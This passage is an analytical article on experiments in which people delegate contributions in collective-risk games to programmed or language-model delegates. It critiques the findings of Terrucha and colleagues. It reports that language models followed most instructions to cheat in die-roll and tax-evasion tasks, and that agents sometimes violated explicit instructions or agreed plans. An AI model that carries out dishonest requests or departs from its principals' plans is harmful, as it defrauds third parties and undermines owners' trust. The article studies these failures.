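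The model's most important assumption is that all three kinds of mistake have the same error rate. The authors chose it for simplicity because they had no experimental evidence for anything else. Typing "2" in each round may well be easier than working out in advance how to respond to every average. If people got each setting wrong 10% of the time but made mistakes in fewer than about 4% of rounds, they would be more likely to finish the game without a mistake by playing it themselves. Someone playing by hand can also notice a mistake and make up for it, but the model includes no strategy that corrects a player's own mistakes. In their later experiment, Terrucha and colleagues found that people who configure delegates lack precision, but they did not measure these error rates. The claim in the title, that committing to the wrong delegate "is better than directly committing mistakes", holds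 only if the two kinds of mistake are similarly common.

### A wrong setting as an alignment problem

Terrucha and her co-authors describe a misconfigured delegate as a problem of value alignment, which means making an AI system act as people intend. Someone may misunderstand what a delegate will do, struggle with its interface or not see how a setting affects the result. The delegate then acts as configured, but not as its owner wanted. The authors compare this to miscommunication between a person and a human representative, and argue that aligning delegates with people's expectations first requires knowing how far the delegates' behaviour differs from those expectations.

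This is a useful way to describe one part of the alignment problem, in which people give the wrong instructions to an obedient system. It leaves out systems that don't follow their instructions. The model also measures the group's success, which is different from alignment. If a selfish owner picks the always-4 delegate by mistake, the delegate is badly misaligned but the group benefits. Correctly picking the delegate that never pays gives that owner a perfectly aligned delegate, but may cause the group to fail.

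It is safe to assume that a rule with four settings will be executed perfectly, but much less safe to assume this of the language-model agents to which people now delegate. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users reported, 13.0% of reports concerned an agent that violated an explicit instruction and 11.5% one that departed from the expected course, such as an agreed plan. These are shares of reported failures, so they do not show how often agents fail. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found similar errors in experiments with a poker simulator. About a third of the interpretable errors by Anthropic's Haiku came from misapplying a rule that the model had just restated, using inputs it had estimated correctly, compared with 8% for DeepSeek. A more detailed plan does not always help. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) analysed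 21,120 runs of a programming agent and found that extra steps early in a plan could make results worse, especially if they clashed with the model's own way of solving the problem.

In the collective-risk dilemma, small lapses of this kind can make the whole group fail. Huynh and colleagues found that six copies of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target. When Qwen3-235B replaced one copy, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, mostly because Qwen tended to stop contributing in the last round. Qwen was not disobeying an owner, since nobody had given it a plan, but an owner who saw it contribute 2 units for nine rounds would have had no reason to expect the lapse. A model of language-model delegates would need to include mistakes made both before and during the game, and delegation would lose some of its advantage.

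One way to restore reliable execution is to have the language model write the delegate's program in advance. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked three models to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into code. People can inspect this code before using it, and it does not change during play. The researchers discarded code that crashed but kept code with faulty strategic logic, which is the same kind of error as a wrong setting in Terrucha's model. They also let simulated users copy whichever combination of model and attitude (selfish or collective) earned more. Every program ran as written, but in large groups selfish strategies took over and the groups did badly.

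## The 2025 online experiment: reprogramming a delegate after failure

A delegate binds its owner for only one game. If the same people play again and can reprogram their delegates, anyone who felt cheated the first time can contribute less. In the second of the two experiments, Terrucha and colleagues tested whether people who delegate keep contributing when they have that chance. The team expected delegating groups to contribute more and succeed more often than groups playing for themselves. Delegating groups did contribute more under one condition, but they did not succeed more often.

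Terrucha ran the sessions online. PNAS accepted the paper in May 2024, more than a year before publishing it.

### The game and the table of settings

Terrucha recruited 460 people through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants, and put them in 115 groups of four. Each person started with 40 units, worth £4, and each group had ten rounds to collect 80 units. The fair share was again 20 units, but the risk was only 50%.

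The team chose a 50% risk because, at that level, paying the fair share and paying nothing give the same average earnings. A group that misses the target at 90% risk has failed to coordinate, but at 50% its members may have preferred to take the chance.

Some groups played for themselves and the others configured delegates. In both conditions, some groups could pay 0, 2 or 4 units per round and the rest could pay 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. After the tenth round, the same groups played a second game. Participants hadn't known about it in advance, so they couldn't have used the first game to build a reputation for the second.

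People who delegated filled in a table with four parts:

- the payment in the first round;
- a first strategy, with a payment for each possible average of what the other three members paid in the previous round;
- a switch point, between 0 and 120 units in the common account;
- a second strategy of the same form, which takes over once the account reaches the switch point.

That makes eight settings with three options and twelve with five. The program rounds the others' average to the nearest available payment, which makes it hard to hit a target exactly. Suppose all four owners in a three-option group set their delegates to pay 2 in the first round, 2 after the others average 2, and 4 after they average 0. The group collects 8 units per round and finishes with exactly 80. If one delegate never pays, the others' average for each of the remaining three is (2 + 2 + 0)/3 = 1.33. This rounds to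 2, so they keep paying 2 instead of switching to 4, and the group finishes with 60.

With five options, the same average rounds to 1. If the three owners program their delegates to contribute 3 units after an average of 1, the delegates alternate between 2 and 3, and the group still finishes on only 75. An owner also can't program a delegate to make up a shortfall late in the game, because nothing in the table refers to the number of rounds left.

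### Contributions and success rates

With three options, delegating groups collected an average of 91.78 units in the first game and 79.85 in the second, significantly more each time than groups playing for themselves. With five options, there was no significant difference in either game. In the abstract, Terrucha and colleagues limit their main finding to when people have few options. VUB's press statement, *How artificial delegates can help us act more socially*, omits that condition but includes Lenaerts's warning that delegates are "not a magical solution".

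The article gives success rates with five options of 91% for people playing for themselves and about 50% for delegates. It also gives first-game totals of 37 out of 44 groups and 42 out of 71. The other counts below are calculated from these figures.

| First game | Groups | Groups that reached the target | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three options, playing for themselves | 22 | 17 | 77% |
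| Three options, delegating | 27 | about 20 | about 74% |
| Five options, playing for themselves | 22 | 20 | 91% |
| Five options, delegating | 44 | about 22 | about 50% |
| All groups playing for themselves | 44 | 37 | 84% |
| All delegating groups | 71 | 42 | 59% |

Nearly all the overall gap comes from the groups with five options, where the difference was significant in both games (p = 0.001). Terrucha and colleagues suggest that five options help people who play for themselves because a selfish player can pay 1 instead of 0, which annoys the others less. They did find far fewer low contributors among these people than among those with three options. A simpler reason may also be that a group 4 units short before the last round can split the sum into 1 each if it has five options, but with three options at least two members must pay nothing while someone else makes up the difference.

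People who delegated also paid something in a larger share of the ten rounds, in both games and with either number of options. But someone who pays 4 units in each of the first five rounds and then stops contributes in half as many rounds as someone who pays 2 in every round, although both pay 20. Paying early and then stopping was much more common among people who played for themselves, so some of the difference reflects timing rather than generosity.

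### Accuracy and precision

Terrucha and colleagues explain the results using the distinction between accuracy and precision from the study of measurement. A set of groups is accurate if its average is close to the target, and precise if the individual groups are close to one another. Suppose the target is 80 units, four groups playing for themselves collect 78, 80, 80 and 82, and four delegating groups collect 64, 76, 84 and 96. Both sets average 80, so both are accurate, but the first is more precise. Three of the groups playing for themselves reach the target, compared with two of the delegating groups.

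The paper presents the fall from 91.78 to 79.85 as a correction. But in a game with a threshold, paying too much on average also provides a safety margin. If each of the four delegating groups in the example pays 12 units more, their totals rise to 76, 88, 96 and 108, and three groups succeed instead of two. Their members still expect to keep about 14.4 units on average, because the extra payments cost as much as the extra success brings in. With delegates this imprecise, everyone would have been better off paying nothing, which leaves an expected 20 units at 50% risk.

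The number of settings may explain part of the imprecision. By the reasoning of the 2024 model of mistakes, a person who gets each setting wrong 10% of the time has a 43% chance of filling in eight settings without a mistake and a 28% chance of filling in twelve, compared with 35% for ten rounds played by hand. The results follow the same order, with delegates doing about as well as people when there were three options and worse when there were five. The comparison is rough because many settings are never used and the drop between the two kinds of delegating group was not statistically significant.

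### Four patterns of contribution

The team used a clustering algorithm to sort all 920 sequences of ten payments (460 people, two games each) into four patterns. Fair contributors paid about 2 units throughout, high contributors paid more, low contributors paid less, and early contributors started above 2 and ended below it. The fair pattern was the most common in every condition, making up 40% to 57% of sequences. High contributors were more common among delegates, and early contributors among people playing for themselves.

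Most delegates paid nearly the same amount in every round, but only 16 of the 284 people who delegated had programmed theirs to pay the same whatever happened. The others wrote conditional rules, but when a group's average hardly changes, a delegate keeps applying the same rule. A delegate that paid little might therefore have paid more in a different group.

Contributions within a group were much more unequal when people delegated, in both games and with either number of options. This inequality matters more at 50% risk than it would at 90%. Huynh and colleagues prove for the six-player game that a successful outcome is stable only if the group hits the target exactly and nobody pays more than the risk times the starting money. The same reasoning gives a limit of 0.5 × 40 = 20 units in Terrucha's game, so the equal split is the only stable way to succeed. Someone who pays 24 keeps 16 even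 if the group succeeds, but could expect at least 20 by paying nothing.

### After a failed first game

The team expected people who had paid more than their share to feel betrayed and pay less in the second game. Among groups that played for themselves, those that had failed the first game paid significantly less in the second than those that had succeeded, and they were more likely to fail again. Delegating groups showed no significant link between the two games. Their members raised their contributions after a failure and lowered them after a success, and they were more likely than other participants to switch between the four patterns.

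Terrucha and colleagues call this resilience and write that delegation "seems fundamental to sustain cooperation in the long term". They suggest that people who decide in advance stay calmer or see a low contribution as a mistake rather than as selfishness.

The evidence for the contrast is thin. Only seven groups that played for themselves failed the first game, five with three options and two with five options. People playing for themselves can repair an accidental shortfall, so they often fail because somebody refused to pay. Delegating groups, 29 of which failed, also fail by accident. Comparing the two sets of failures therefore mixes the effect of delegation with the effect of the reason for failure. Groups may also have given up out of self-interest rather than spite, since a group that expects to miss the target again earns most by paying nothing.

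Between the games, all participants saw what each member of their group had earned, but those who delegated also saw one another's programs. They could find out that a low contributor had written a conditional rule rather than set out to free-ride. The authors suggest, for future work, that seeing the programs might make people more forgiving. Since the participants who delegated in this experiment had already seen them, this could explain the result without any effect of delegation on emotions. Hiding the programs from half of the delegating groups would test this explanation.

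Some of the adjustment would have happened by chance. Failed groups had by definition contributed less than 80 units, and successful ones at least 80. If errors in the settings are partly random, new settings will bring both kinds of group closer to the average, even if nobody learned anything. Comparing individuals also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the four members of a group share one outcome.

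People who delegated did not abandon the target after missing it, and they changed their settings in a sensible direction. That is a useful finding about how people correct errors, but it doesn't show that delegation is needed to sustain cooperation, and two games are too few to measure long-term effects. The groups that sustained cooperation best were those whose members played for themselves with five options, and 91% of them succeeded in each game.

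### The contrast with 2022

In Brussels, delegating groups had succeeded about 20 percentage points more often than people playing for themselves. Terrucha and colleagues give three possible reasons why this did not happen online. The Brussels groups had six members, and a delegate that responds to the whole group's payments may be more useful when there are more people to track. The risk there was 90%, which may have provoked stronger feelings about selfish players. The Brussels participants also had only three options, which leads to more payments of zero and makes cooperation harder to sustain without a delegate.

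Of the three, only the number of options varied within the online experiment, and it can't fully explain why the Brussels advantage disappeared, because online groups with three options also succeeded about equally often whether they delegated or not. Among other differences, the Brussels delegates automatically stopped paying at the target, while online participants had to arrange this through the switch point. There may also be nothing to explain, since the difference Fernández Domingos and colleagues found was small enough to be chance.

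### Delegation and cheating

Three months after the PNAS paper, the head of Terrucha's present group published much less favourable results. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reported 13 experiments on whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. In the basic task, participants saw ten die rolls and reported each one, earning from 1 cent for reporting a 1 to 6 cents for reporting a 6. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others delegated the reports in one of three ways, which differed in how openly they had to ask for a lie.

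| How people reported | What they had to do | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Report each roll | about 95% |
| Rules | State what the machine should report for each number | about 75% |
| Training data | Choose one of three sets of example reports | about 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The first study had 597 participants. A second, with 801, let people choose whether to delegate. About half did, and the figures were almost the same. The dial exaggerates the drop a little, because only one of its seven positions counted as honest, but the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues used a continuous measure of cheating. Their explanation is that vague instructions let people profit from a lie without spelling it out.

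In further studies, people wrote instructions in ordinary language, and other people or language models carried them out. Human agents followed between 25% and 40% of the requests to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The four models tested (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) followed about 95% of such requests in the die task and about 60% in a tax evasion task. Adding an explicit ban to the end of the instructions reduced cheating the most, but usually did not stop it completely. These models are several generations old, so the compliance rates may not apply to current ones.

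Cheating on a die roll differs from missing a shared target in two ways. A false report always earns the cheater money, whatever others do, while a player who withholds money in the collective-risk dilemma may cause everyone to lose, including that player. A false report is also plainly wrong, whereas contributing nothing at 50% risk can be a reasonable choice for the whole group. Köbis and colleagues note that their tasks have no social component.

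The interface also matters. Terrucha's participants had to write down a payment for every situation, which is closest to the rules condition in the study by Köbis and colleagues, where honesty fell least. Her results are therefore no reason to feel reassured about delegates that work from a vague goal. Even with explicit rules, honesty fell by 20 percentage points, which Köbis and colleagues had not expected.

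People may also choose to delegate to avoid responsibility. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) asked participants to choose between two real donations, one that would help a single child and one that would help seven. Participants delegated this decision more often when the delegate was an AI than when it was another person, and shifting responsibility seems to be part of the reason. Terrucha assigned people to delegates, so her experiment can't detect this motive.

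### Delegates that run on language models

There appears to be no direct replication of the PNAS experiment, but several later studies bear on its main problem, the gap between what owners want and what their delegates achieve. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three with help from a language model that was better at the game than they were. The model could suggest offers as an adviser, comment on a person's own offers, or trade alone as a delegate. Only the delegate significantly raised the group's total gains, because people often changed or ignored the adviser's good suggestions. Yet only 19% liked the delegate best, compared with 44% for the adviser. Delegation helped in this study because the model supplied the plan, whereas Terrucha's participants had to supply it themselves and lost precision in doing so.

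Language models can be precise. When Huynh and colleagues had six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite play together, nearly all of them contributed exactly 2 units in every round. But what a model does precisely may not be what its owner wants. Four of the five models contributed even when the risk was zero and a contribution could achieve nothing. When the researchers told Claude Haiku 4.5 that only its own final payoff mattered, its average contribution at zero risk fell from 18 units to 0.3. At 10% risk it still contributed about 20, although a player who cares about average earnings would contribute nothing (a very cautious player might contribute). The choice of model also matters. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), models trained to reason step by step before answering cooperated less in public goods games than models without that training.

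Other people's reactions can also undo the benefit. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) ran two-player games with 3,552 participants for *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*. In the prisoner's dilemma, 56% cooperated when a person made the other player's decision and 49% when ChatGPT did, even though a person received the money either way. The difference disappeared when players could not tell whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding. In the PNAS experiment, either everyone in a group delegated or nobody did, so it did not test how people would treat a single member who delegated to a program.

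Terrucha and Köbis have since begun to study delegation together, in a preregistered programme designed for 3,200 people. Terrucha presented the first results at a conference in Japan in June 2026, according to *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* (2026), a news item from their research centre, RC Trust. Participants instructed their delegates through rules, goals, training data or written prompts. Delegation made people more generous in the dictator game, in which one person decides how much to give another. It made them less cooperative in the other three games: the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the snowdrift game. In the stag hunt, cooperating benefits a player only if the other player cooperates too. In the snowdrift game, each player would like the other to do the work, but both suffer if nobody does.

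RC Trust gives no effect sizes, and its four games each have two players and no running total. But the stag hunt, like the collective-risk dilemma at high risk, has two stable outcomes. Participants were also more likely to delegate again if delegating had earned them more money than playing for themselves. If that holds in the collective-risk dilemma, many of the owners in the PNAS experiment would have stopped delegating after the first game, before they could correct their settings.
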